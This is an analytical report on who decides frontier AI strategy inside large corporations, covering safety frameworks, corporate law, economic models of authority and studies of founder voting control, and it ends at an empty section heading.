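# Who Controls Frontier AI Strategy Inside Large Corporations

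## Who takes the decisions that make up a company's frontier AI strategy

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds its most capable AI models. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, but he had never controlled Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that his successor would answer to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

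Much of the most capable AI comes from research units inside large corporations, such as Google DeepMind at Alphabet, Superintelligence Labs at Meta, Microsoft AI at Microsoft and xAI at SpaceX. Each has a research leader, who heads the unit or sets its scientific direction. Above the research leader are a chief executive, a board of directors and the shareholders. Together they decide the company's frontier AI strategy, meaning its choices about its most capable models, from what to research to when to stop. How much of this the research leader decides varies a lot, and job titles don't reliably show it.

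### The decisions

Seven kinds of decision make up most of a frontier AI strategy. The last column gives the usual pattern in large companies, though individual companies may differ.

| Decision | What it settles | Who normally signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Which methods and abilities the unit works on | The research leader, within goals the chief executive sets |
| Compute allocation | How the company divides its AI chips and computing time among research, products and outside customers | The chief executive, with the heads of finance and cloud; the board approves the largest spending |
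| Training runs | Which models to train, how large, and when to start | The research leader, within the computing budget |
| Release | Who gets to use a finished model, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which others can then copy and run) | A senior AI executive after a safety review; the chief executive for flagship or disputed models |
| Customers | Whom the company sells to, armed forces included | The head of sales or cloud; the chief executive for sensitive contracts |
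| Safety stops | When to halt training or withdraw a model | Usually the executives who approve releases |
| Senior hiring | Who leads the unit and its main teams, and at what pay | The research leader for teams; the chief executive for the research leader |

Compute allocation probably constrains all the other strategic decisions. A research leader may be free to choose any direction but unable to train a large model because the chips are busy running the company's products or serving cloud customers who have paid for them. Compute commitments are also so large that chief executives and boards decide on them, even if the head of research disagrees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tying AI decisions to named people, cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.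 Much of that money is committed years ahead.

Release decisions have the best public record, because many developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria. Ten of the twelve developers scored 50% or more for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, and executives typically had the final say. OpenAI's policy left it to the company's leadership to accept any remaining risk, while Anthropic's gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored highly for giving the board a role in these decisions.

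Anthropic and OpenAI documented their risk governance more clearly than the big US technology corporations did. Anthropic scored 49% overall and OpenAI 35%, against 25% for Microsoft, 21% for Amazon, 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but its replacement mentions an "appropriate governance function", which doesn't tell outsiders who decides. The scores measure documentation, so a company with careful private procedures and a vague public policy would score badly.

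Meta has since rewritten its policy and announced the new version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is unusually specific about who makes decisions. The Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk together assign each model a risk level. One passage lets either of them approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The discrepancy may not matter much in practice because the Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, but this also means that the person checking the risk works for the person approving the launch. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance.

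An executive's signature on a release can also come too late to change much. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Somebody has already chosen which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, and those choices may have made the launch hard to refuse by the time the file reaches a senior executive. Researchers therefore have some influence that no organisation chart shows, and even with the full paperwork it is hard to say who "decided" to release a model.

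Companies' commitments to stop are weaker than their procedures for going ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave no developer more than 50% for its commitment to halt development when its safeguards fall short. xAI's policy, for instance, was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. In a February 2026 policy revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop counts for little until someone has used or tested it, and they ask companies to publish who holds each such power and who can override it. Their paper is a proposal and offers no evidence that publication would change anyone's behaviour, but it is sensible to ask whether any claimed veto has been used or tested.

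Companies have hardly any public procedure for deciding which customers to serve, and outsiders mostly learn of these decisions when staff object. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), several Google employees publicly said they had resigned over an April 2026 deal giving the US military use of the company's technology. Their resignations are good evidence of a dispute, but they do not establish who at Google approved the contract or whether anyone running DeepMind had a say.

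### From the shareholders to the research leader

In a US company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive appoints the research leader, sometimes through another executive. The legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional pattern of authority as a triangle with the shareholders at its base.

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, so that state's law is the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The next section leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board. Apple and Microsoft are not Delaware companies, but Open Casebook notes that every state has an equivalent rule.

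The board and the managers to whom it delegates make business decisions, such as whether to train a larger model or sell to an army. Shareholders own the company but can't directly tell it what to do. They vote on directors and on certain fundamental changes, such as amendments to the charter. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* adds that some major transactions need the consent of both shareholders and the board.

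In Delaware, shareholders who hold a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause. Cumulative voting, which lets a minority concentrate its votes on one candidate, also protects directors whom such a minority could have elected.

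The research leader is at the bottom of this chain and has the least legal protection of anyone on it. Corporate law gives the role no powers of its own. All of its authority is delegated, and the person who delegated it can usually take it back. The reporting line matters so much because a manager's superior can reassign, fund or dismiss them.

An executive can report to more than one boss. In June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Koray Kavukcuoglu took a new post reporting directly to Pichai while remaining DeepMind's chief technology officer, a role in which he reported to Hassabis. An executive in this position can carry out the more senior boss's wishes without going through the other. When Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind a year later, Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that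 little had changed, because he was already running the unit day to day. That is a columnist's judgment, but it illustrates a distinction between formal and real authority that matters in every company with a research unit. Formal authority is the legal or contractual right to make or overrule a decision. Real authority is actual influence over the outcome, and someone can have a lot of it without any formal right.

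### Votes, ownership and separate companies

Most shares carry one vote each. Supervoting shares carry more, usually ten, and their holders are usually founders. A person or group's voting power is the share of all shareholder votes they can cast, and their economic stake is the share of the company's value they own. The two match when all shares carry one vote, but supervoting shares can give their holders more voting power than their economic stake would.

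Take a company with 1,000 shares of equal value. The founder owns 100 supervoting shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns the other 900, with one vote each. The founder then casts 1,000 votes out of 1,900, or 52.6%, on an economic stake of 10%. More generally, suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares, all of them with *k* votes, and nobody else has supervoting shares. The founder's voting power is then

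*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*),

which passes one half as soon as *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is one eleventh, about 9.1% of the company. If some of the other investors' shares carry no votes at all, the founder needs even less.

A controlling holder is a person or group with enough voting power to elect the board alone. Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules use a broader term, "controlling stockholder", which includes anyone with a contractual right to choose most of the board. It also covers anyone who has at least a third of the voting power and authority over the management, if the combination works in practice like a majority. So a founder who runs the company with 35% of the votes might be a controlling stockholder in a Delaware court and still lose a contested board election.

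Even a controlling shareholder has no right, as a shareholder, to order a training run or block a release. They have to act through the board, and can replace directors who refuse with people who will comply, either immediately or over a few elections. Directors know this, so they seldom have to be replaced. A controlling shareholder who is also the chief executive, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta, can give the order in that role.

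The legal form of the research unit also matters, though less than one might expect. A subsidiary is a separate company owned by a parent company. It has its own board or managers, and it can sign contracts and hold property in its own name. A division is legally part of the company it belongs to. The parent's chief executive can split it, merge it with another division or replace its head with a memo, and even a division head with the title "chief executive" has only the powers that the parent grants.

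Turning a division into a subsidiary does not by itself make it independent. The parent owns the shares, so it chooses the subsidiary's directors, just as a controlling shareholder chooses the parent's. Independence would require a charter or contract in which the parent gives up some of its rights as a shareholder, for example by letting outsiders fill board seats that it cannot take back. A research leader negotiating for autonomy therefore has to ask for specific rights over directors, money and technology.

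### Comparing one company with another

Research units differ so much in size and history that a general account of who "has influence" in each would be hard to compare. Five facts give a common basis:

1. who held the votes;
2. whom the research leader reported to;
3. who controlled computing and money;
4. one decision on which the research leader and the company disagreed;
5. who prevailed.

Disagreements between a research leader and a chief executive are the main evidence of which one is in charge, because outsiders can't tell while the two want the same thing.

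Company filings show almost exactly who holds the votes, because US securities rules require listed companies to disclose large holdings and their voting power. But filings show who has the right to decide, not who actually does, and a founder with a majority may leave AI entirely to others. Investment contracts have the same limitation. Published policies are even weaker evidence, since a company can ignore its own. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share its test results.

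Public announcements usually reveal who reports to whom. Evidence about who controls computing, and about the disagreements themselves, comes mostly from interviews, leaked messages and memoirs by people who often have a reputation to defend or a grievance to air. Sworn testimony is better because lying under oath is a crime, but it covers only what lawyers ask about matters that end up in court. Quiet compromises leave few traces, and a research leader who expects a refusal may never make the request. Known cases therefore probably overstate how often the two sides clash, and may understate how often the chief executive prevails without a dispute.

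Statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of companies, so they do not rely on a few famous quarrels. They can test, for example, whether founder-controlled companies tend to spend more on research or produce lower returns for other shareholders. But most of the companies studied are in other industries, and very few have ever had a unit that trains frontier models, so the averages are at best a starting guess about Alphabet or Meta.

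## What theory predicts: formal authority, information and the right to overrule

A chief executive can nearly always overrule a research leader, but often doesn't. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this with a model in which control depends on who knows more. A boss who can't tell good projects from bad ones does better to approve the specialist's choice, even if the specialist has somewhat different aims.

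### The model

A boss and a specialist can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates. Each would bring the boss a profit and the specialist a private benefit, such as new skills or a chance to show ability. Some are so bad that picking a project blindly is worse than doing nothing.

The boss's favourite project earns a profit of *B*, and the specialist's favourite yields a private benefit of *b*. The boss expects a profit of only *αB* from the specialist's favourite, and the specialist expects a benefit of *βb* from the boss's. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each side does out of the other's choice.

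The boss has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The specialist has probability *e* of learning the same. Both can raise their chances by working harder, but each increase takes more effort than the last, as described by the functions *g*ₚ(*E*) and *g*ₐ(*e*). The specialist earns a fixed wage, so has no financial reason to favour the boss's project.

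Suppose the boss keeps formal authority. An informed boss picks their own favourite, and an uninformed boss approves whatever an informed specialist proposes. The payoffs are

boss: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

specialist: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*).

Now suppose the boss delegates formal authority and can't take it back. An informed specialist goes ahead with their own favourite, and the boss's knowledge counts only when the specialist has none:

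boss: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

specialist: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*ₐ(*e*).

The specialist's choice therefore decides the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e* when the boss keeps authority, and with probability *e* under delegation.

When the boss keeps authority, the boss's closer attention to the projects also weakens the specialist's incentive to search. A small increase in *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to the specialist, because a discovery matters only if the boss is uninformed. Under delegation the same increase is worth (1 − *βE*)*b*, which is more unless *β* is 1. In ordinary supervision, closer inspection makes people behave better. A tax inspector, for example, knows in advance what cheating looks like. But in research nobody knows beforehand which project is right, and the boss wants the specialist to find out.

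The first, second and fourth rows of the table fix the specialist's *e* at 0.8. In the third row, the specialist responds to the boss's attention. Assuming a cost of effort of *be*²/2, the specialist's best choice is *e* = 1 − *E*.

| Case | *E* | *e* | Specialist's choice decides | Boss's choice decides | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant boss | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Attentive boss, specialist works as before | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
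| Attentive boss, specialist works less | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Delegation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Closer attention can leave the boss worse off. Before subtracting the cost of anyone's effort, the boss expects 0.2*B* + 0.64*αB* in the first row and 0.7*B* + 0.09*αB* in the third. The first is larger when *α* is above about 0.91. A boss who mostly agrees with the specialist would do better to stay away, but the specialist has no reason to believe a promise to do so, because an informed boss will always want to choose. Having too many other units to look after makes the promise credible, and Aghion and Tirole show that a company benefits from overloading its bosses a little for this reason.

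### When a founder comes back to work on AI

Suppose a founder who had left AI to the research leader returns to work on it every day. Votes, titles and reporting lines stay the same, but *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The share of decisions settled by the research leader's choice falls from 64% to 24%, or to 9% if the research leader also puts in less effort. An outsider reading company filings would see no change. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whose favour people inside the organisation seek.

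*E* measures knowledge, though, and hours spent are a poor guide to it. A founder may attend every meeting and still be unable to judge a training method. In the model, such a founder knows this and defers. Real founders may not, and the model doesn't cover a boss who is confident but wrong.

Several other conditions shift real authority towards the specialist even if the boss keeps the formal right. When a decision is urgent, a boss with no time to investigate tends to approve. The specialist also gains authority when the boss has a reputation for intervening only in important matters, or when pay is tied to results. Having several bosses can increase or reduce the specialist's authority, since the specialist may play them off against each other, or each of them may have a veto.

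In frontier AI, competition makes decisions urgent, which favours the research leader, but the sums involved give the chief executive a strong reason to become informed. General Electric in the 1980s is a useful precedent. Its head office managed the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise left them largely alone, but it was deeply involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. AI research looks much more like those two businesses than the mature ones.

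The model also gives a rule for which decisions a boss should hand over to keep a specialist happy. The boss loses *B*(1 − *α*) when the specialist chooses, and the specialist loses *b*(1 − *β*) when the boss does. The boss should hand over the decisions for which the first loss is small relative to the second. Freedom to publish is a plausible example, because it matters a lot to researchers and does a company little harm until rivals can build a competing product from the papers.

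A boss who keeps authority can also end up with less information, because a specialist who expects interference may hold back facts that would make it easier. In the model this happens whenever *β* is smaller than *e*, so a specialist with *e* = 0.8 volunteers such facts only if the boss's favourite is worth at least 80% as much to the specialist as their own. A founder who returns because of a disagreement may therefore hear less from the research leader than before.

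Some companies use an arrangement between the two extremes, in which the specialist can start a project without approval and the boss can stop it later, but only at a loss. Training runs often work like this, because cancelling one halfway wastes the computing already used. The boss will step in only if letting the run continue seems worse than wasting that computing.

### Who owns the chips

Formal authority in a company comes mostly from owning assets. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, started from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. A contract can list specific rights, but the owner of the asset decides everything it leaves open. They call the owner's rights over these open matters residual rights of control. If a publisher has paid a printer for a fixed number of books and then wants another print run, the owner of the printing press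 decides whether it happens.

The same applies to chips, since a developer that has rented a fixed amount of computing power must ask the data centre's owner for more if it wants a second training run. A research unit inside a large company is in a weaker position because it usually has no contract even for the first run.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership to the power to keep other people from using an asset. Their example is a chef on a yacht. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer, but only aboard this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to split the 240 equally with the skipper and the customer. The chef's share would be 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper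 and split the 240 with only the customer. The chef's share is then 120, which makes learning worthwhile. People work to please whoever controls the asset they will need, and researchers who need chips next year have the same reason to please whoever allocates the chips.

Data and model weights fit the theory less neatly. A company can restrict access to its users' data and keep weights on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Publishing weights permanently gives up the power to exclude others from using them, so a release decision can also be a decision about control. Hart and Moore also argue that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, because separate owners could each withhold their asset to demand better terms. Weights are close to useless without chips, so a research unit that won ownership of its models but not of the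 chips would still depend on its parent.

The yacht story depends on there being no other yacht nearby. Leading AI researchers, however, can often take their skills to a rival with just as many chips, and a company can't own what they know. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that some chief executives, whatever their formal powers, dominate their boards because directors think them irreplaceable. A research leader with such a reputation should have similar power over a chief executive for as long as the reputation lasts.

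*The Firm as a Subeconomy* raises the more basic objection that the Hart–Moore model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The difference matters here because the company, rather than its founder, owns the data centres, and the founder controls them only through votes, the board and executive office.

### The case for and against founder control

Goshen and Hamdani (2013), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, support letting founders keep control by arguing that entrepreneurs want it mainly to make the whole company worth more, and that all investors share the gains in proportion to their holdings if the plan works. Economists have usually assumed that controlling shareholders want to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. The paper defines a "vision" as any strategy that the entrepreneur genuinely believes will earn more than the market return.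 Other investors may not share that belief, and the entrepreneur may have no way of proving it to them.

A long-term bet on AI fits this description well. It can look like waste for years, and shareholders who could remove the founder might do so just before it paid off. Goshen and Hamdani name Google and Facebook among the companies that went public with two classes of shares so that their founders could keep control indefinitely. They want the law to protect the founder's control as well as minority shareholders' investment.

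But a founder with a sincere vision can still be wrong, and bears only part of the loss. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company but casts most of the votes. A project that loses the company $1 billion costs this founder $100 million. If the prestige of running the project is worth $150 million to the founder, it goes ahead. A founder who owned half the company would stand to lose $500 million and would drop it. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns of founders whose costly visions increase their personal impact and expose the company to excessive risk. It adds that Delaware's courts have sometimes deferred to such founders and sometimes widened the definition of control in order to review the founders' decisions more strictly.

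Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue against making founder control permanent, even if it is a good idea when a company first sells shares to the public. The founder's skill may fade or the business may change. Founders who sell shares over time also bear less of the cost of their mistakes, but still have strong reasons to keep control. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let supervoting shares expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them. Google went public in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have run out at both by 2022.

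The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a founder's vision could be worth protecting for ten years but not for thirty. Investors who bought into a search engine or a social network accepted the founder's judgment about that business, but the same votes now protect a very different and much more expensive bet on AI. Goshen and Hamdani's argument can cover this second vision as well as the first, but Bebchuk and Kastiel's renewal vote would at least require the founder to persuade other shareholders.

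### Why promises of autonomy are hard to enforce

A company that buys a research laboratory often promises to leave it alone, but Grossman and Hart explain why the promise is weak. The owner "cannot commit himself to intervene selectively", because the residual rights cover exactly the situations nobody could describe in advance.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, sets out what such a promise would require. The buyer would have to let the acquired unit keep its earnings, intervene only when that brought a net gain, and report and share the gain honestly. The unit would have to take proper care of assets it no longer owned. None of these promises enforces itself. The buyer controls the accounts and can shift costs, and careless use of equipment is discovered late. Independent companies can take such disputes to court, but within a single company management decides them. A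 division can't sue its parent, because in law the two are the same company. Individual employees can sue over their own contracts, but that doesn't give the laboratory control of its research.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, conclude that a boss can never truly give away decision rights inside an organisation, but Aghion and Tirole allow that a contract, a charter, custom or the law might give a subordinate the final say. Baker and colleagues are probably closer to the truth for an ordinary division.

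Informal promises can still hold if the boss would lose enough later by breaking them. The reading notes *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* (2010) set out the condition. Suppose honouring a promise of autonomy means accepting a $2 billion loss today, and the boss discounts the future at 10% a year. The boss keeps the promise only if an autonomous unit is worth at least $200 million a year more than one under direct control. If today's loss is $20 billion, autonomy has to be worth an extra $2 billion a year. A boss who could easily keep the promise when the laboratory was small may therefore break it once the laboratory has a frontier developer's computing bills.

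A subsidiary can in principle sue its parent for breach of contract, but the parent chooses the directors who decide whether to sue. A Delaware case shows how far such directors can go in favouring the parent. In August 1986 Panhandle Eastern, a gas pipeline company, decided to spin off its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko by giving the shares to its own shareholders. The day before the shares were distributed, Anadarko's board voted three to two for contract changes that favoured Panhandle. All three directors who voted in favour held senior posts at Panhandle or its other subsidiaries. Anadarko's general counsel had warned the board that approving unfair contracts would breach its duty to the incoming shareholders. A new board rescinded the changes, and Anadarko sued.

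In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Anadarko. Justice Walsh held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. They owed nothing to Anadarko's future shareholders until those people had their shares. The Delaware Court of Chancery agreed in 2006. WilmerHale's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment* (2006) quotes its statement that such subsidiaries are "expected to operate for the benefit of their parent corporations". The parent's board owes them no fiduciary duty in return.

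Insolvency is an exception. *Fiduciary Duties Owed to Subsidiary* (Salazar, 2006) describes a ruling that directors of an insolvent subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself and to its creditors. The exception does little to help a research unit with a rich parent.

Outside shareholders make more of a difference. The oil company ARCO owned 80% of a chemicals company that was sold to Lyondell, and a minority shareholder sued, alleging that the directors had let ARCO control the sale. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the complaint should not have been dismissed, according to LexPlug's summary of *McMullin v. Beran*. So selling some of a laboratory's shares to outsiders would give someone other than the parent standing to sue, but it wouldn't give them control of the research, because a parent with 80% of the votes still picks the board.

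A veto is more direct. A contract could give an outside shareholder or trustee the right to block a release or a military sale, though a veto can't be used to obtain chips. A charter could reserve such decisions for an independent board, which is roughly what DeepMind later sought from Google. But a parent that holds all the votes can rewrite the charter unless amendments need an outsider's consent. Each of these devices also needs an outside enforcer who has the right to go to court, knows enough to tell when the parent has broken its word, and doesn't depend on the parent for money.

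### Four predictions

1. When a founder or chief executive begins working on AI every day, the research leader will start losing disagreements, even if no votes or titles change. A research leader who went on winning them would be evidence against the model.
2. Research leaders will have the most freedom while AI is a small part of the company's spending, and will lose it as the computing bill grows.
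3. If no outsider can enforce a promise of autonomy, the parent will break it once keeping it costs more than the laboratory's goodwill is worth.
4. A founder's supervoting shares will make little difference to whether a research leader can win an argument with the chief executive, because any chief executive with the board's support can overrule or replace the head of a division. The shares will matter more for how long the company keeps funding an AI bet that its other shareholders dislike.

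## Statistical studies of founder voting control and corporate research labs

Statistical studies can test some of this theory. Most compare dual-class companies, which have supervoting shares alongside ordinary ones, with companies where every share has one vote. They measure what happens when outside shareholders can't remove a founder. They can't test the part about arguments between a chief executive and a research leader, because the data don't include what the research leader wanted.

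None of these studies analyzes frontier AI developers separately, and the companies in them were far smaller. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) has the longest US panel, from 1971 to 2022. The average dual-class company in that panel had book assets of about $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the estimated maximum value of Anthropic's recent computing agreements.

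The mix of companies with unequal voting rights has also changed. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) covers 3,290 US companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. The share listing with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% to about 35%. Until 2014, technology companies were no more likely than others to list this way, but since 2015 they have been much more likely to. Studies using 1990s data are mostly about family businesses and media groups.

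### Votes and company value

Studies in this literature usually measure a company's value by Tobin's q, the market value of its capital divided by the book value. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) related Tobin's q to insiders' holdings in US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and a 40% economic stake. Tobin's q was higher when insiders had a larger economic stake and lower when they had more votes.

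Founders choose their share structure, so the votes may not have caused the lower value. Gompers and colleagues tried to address this by predicting dual-class status from features a company already had when it listed, such as being named after a person. Adams and Ferreira object that such a name usually indicates a founding family, which can affect value in other ways. With Gompers and colleagues' correction, the effect of votes mostly lost statistical significance, while the effect of the economic stake generally kept it. The better-supported finding is therefore that companies do well when insiders own a large share of them, which plausibly applies to AI companies too.

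*Incentives vs. Control* (2004), an earlier paper by the same three, found that capital spending rose with insiders' stakes and fell with their votes, as did combined spending on research and advertising. Gompers and colleagues concluded that entrenched managers invest too little, whereas people usually worry that founders with an AI vision will spend too much. The result is a poor guide to AI laboratories because the combined measure doesn't separate research from advertising, and the most common industries in the sample included publishing and retail.

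A study by Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), which Adams and Ferreira review, is more relevant to data centres because it concerns big projects that a controlling shareholder could push through. Across up to 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, large capital spending added less to shareholder value the further insiders' share of the votes exceeded their economic stake. This is a correlation, with no correction for founders' choice of structure.

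The difference in value between dual-class and single-class companies also depends on their age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, using US listings from 1980 to 2019. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies' average Tobin's q was 14% higher (3.20 against 2.81, in the published version). The premium then shrank and became a discount after seven to nine years. Over that time, insiders sold shares but kept most of their votes, and the companies that lost the most value were those where the gap between insiders' share of votes and their ownership stake widened.

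The early premium belonged to companies with a founder younger than 49, the median age in the sample, in a top job. Alphabet and Meta are well past the age at which the average dual-class company began to trade at a discount. SpaceX is at the age when the average company had a premium, but Elon Musk was in his mid-fifties when it listed in June 2026.

Cremers and colleagues warn that companies already in high demand may be able to insist on dual-class shares, and that their value then falls back for reasons unrelated to the share structure. Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues lend some support to this concern in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021). They found that the gap between founders' voting power and their economic stakes is widest where founders have the most bargaining power. Founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of US listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and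 such listings were more likely in industries with plenty of private capital. A founder who can easily raise money elsewhere can ask for more votes. AI founders have been in that position for years, so a high valuation for a founder-controlled AI company is weak evidence that the control created the value.

### Patents and research spending

Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual-class share structure and innovation*, matched dual-class companies with single-class companies that had similar defences against takeovers. Companies whose insiders had disproportionate control produced more and better patents and got more out of their research spending. The benefit was concentrated in companies short of money and in highly competitive industries, and it depended on having innovative insiders.

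The same researchers had explained why they measured innovation by patents in *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Insiders can decide how much to spend on research but not whether it leads to a patent, so spending is easier to manipulate. The researchers also counted patents that executives filed in their own names, which the law allows only if the executive worked on the invention. Dual-class companies had more and better patents of this kind.

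Founders resemble the innovative insiders in this study only if they contribute to the AI research themselves rather than just pay for it. The study's financing condition fits Alphabet and Meta poorly because advertising profits have paid for most of their AI work. It is a much better fit for a company that has to raise capital for each new data centre.

Kim and colleagues used a stronger method than comparing different companies. They followed 186 companies that switched from single-class to dual-class shares and compared their changes with those at companies that did not switch. The table shows the estimated differences.

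| Years after the switch | Change in Tobin's q | Change in the chance of having any cited patents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +0.19 | +5 percentage points |
| 4–7 | +0.18 | +5 percentage points |
| 8–11 | +0.06 | +13 percentage points |

The last figure for q and the middle figure for patents are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies gained value soon after the switch and lost the gain within about ten years, but their innovation kept improving. The reverse change, from dual-class to single-class shares at 224 companies, lowered value and patent citations, but value later recovered.

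Before the switch, the companies' value and patents had followed the same trends as other companies', so the switchers weren't already improving faster. But a founder could still have adopted supervoting shares because a research programme was about to start. Kim and colleagues also used a New York Stock Exchange rule that kept its listed companies from adopting dual-class shares until 1986. They compared 22 companies that switched on other exchanges with similar companies on the New York exchange. Value rose by about as much as in the main results, but this comparison did not cover patents.

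Most of the improvement came from companies that began to produce cited patents, with no clear increase among companies that already had them. Google and Meta have had productive research laboratories for many years, so this finding provides little evidence about whether founder control makes those laboratories better. It might apply to a company that enters AI from another industry.

Studies disagree about how long the research benefit lasts. Baran and colleagues' 2018 summary puts it at about five years after listing, and their published paper puts it at up to ten. In 2019 Kim and Michaely reported that innovation at dual-class companies got worse with age compared with single-class ones. The 2026 paper replaces that one and reaches the opposite conclusion, even when the sample is limited to companies that listed with dual-class shares. These results are too sensitive to the method to reliably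 predict what a company that has been listed for 22 years, such as Alphabet, will do.

Changes in the law partly avoid the problem of founders choosing their own share structure, because a regulator decides for many companies at once. In *Dual Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) studied how stock markets reacted to several such regulatory events. According to one sentence of their abstract, returns rose when dual-class shares became less likely to be available, yet they conclude overall that the shares raise valuations.

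The long-run results are clearer. Research output, company value and profitability all fell after bans on dual-class shares. Investors viewed these shares most favourably at research-intensive and well-governed companies.

Patents are also a worse measure of frontier AI than of most industries. A developer may keep a training method secret or publish it without patenting it, and a patent count doesn't show how good a model is.

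Evidence on capital spending may be more useful. Kim and colleagues looked at companies with weak sales growth, which might be expected to cut back. Capital spending followed investment opportunities, as measured by q, at single-class companies but hardly responded to them at dual-class companies more than 12 years old. Kim and colleagues interpret this as founders protecting what they have built at shareholders' expense. The result also fits the prediction that a founder's votes affect how long a company keeps funding an AI bet, although a founder could equally use those votes to protect an older business from AI.

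### How long founders stay in charge

On average, supervoting shares don't seem to keep chief executives in their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira estimate that, over the ten years after listing, chief executives served 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 at single-class ones. For founders the difference was seven weeks, with a margin of error of several months either way. Being a founder mattered more than the shares did, since founders served 1.12 years longer than other chief executives.

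Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) followed 79 venture-backed dual-class companies and two similar single-class companies for each. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 at the others. Takeovers explain the whole gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, chief executives in both groups left at almost the same rate, about 7% a year, and poor performance explained a similar proportion of departures. Alphabet and Meta are now so large that a takeover is hardly plausible, so protection from takeovers matters less to them than it did to companies in the sample.

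These averages are weak evidence about the founders who stay longest. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta for the 14 years since it listed, and there are too few similar cases to measure statistically what his votes contributed.

### Where the laboratory sits in the company

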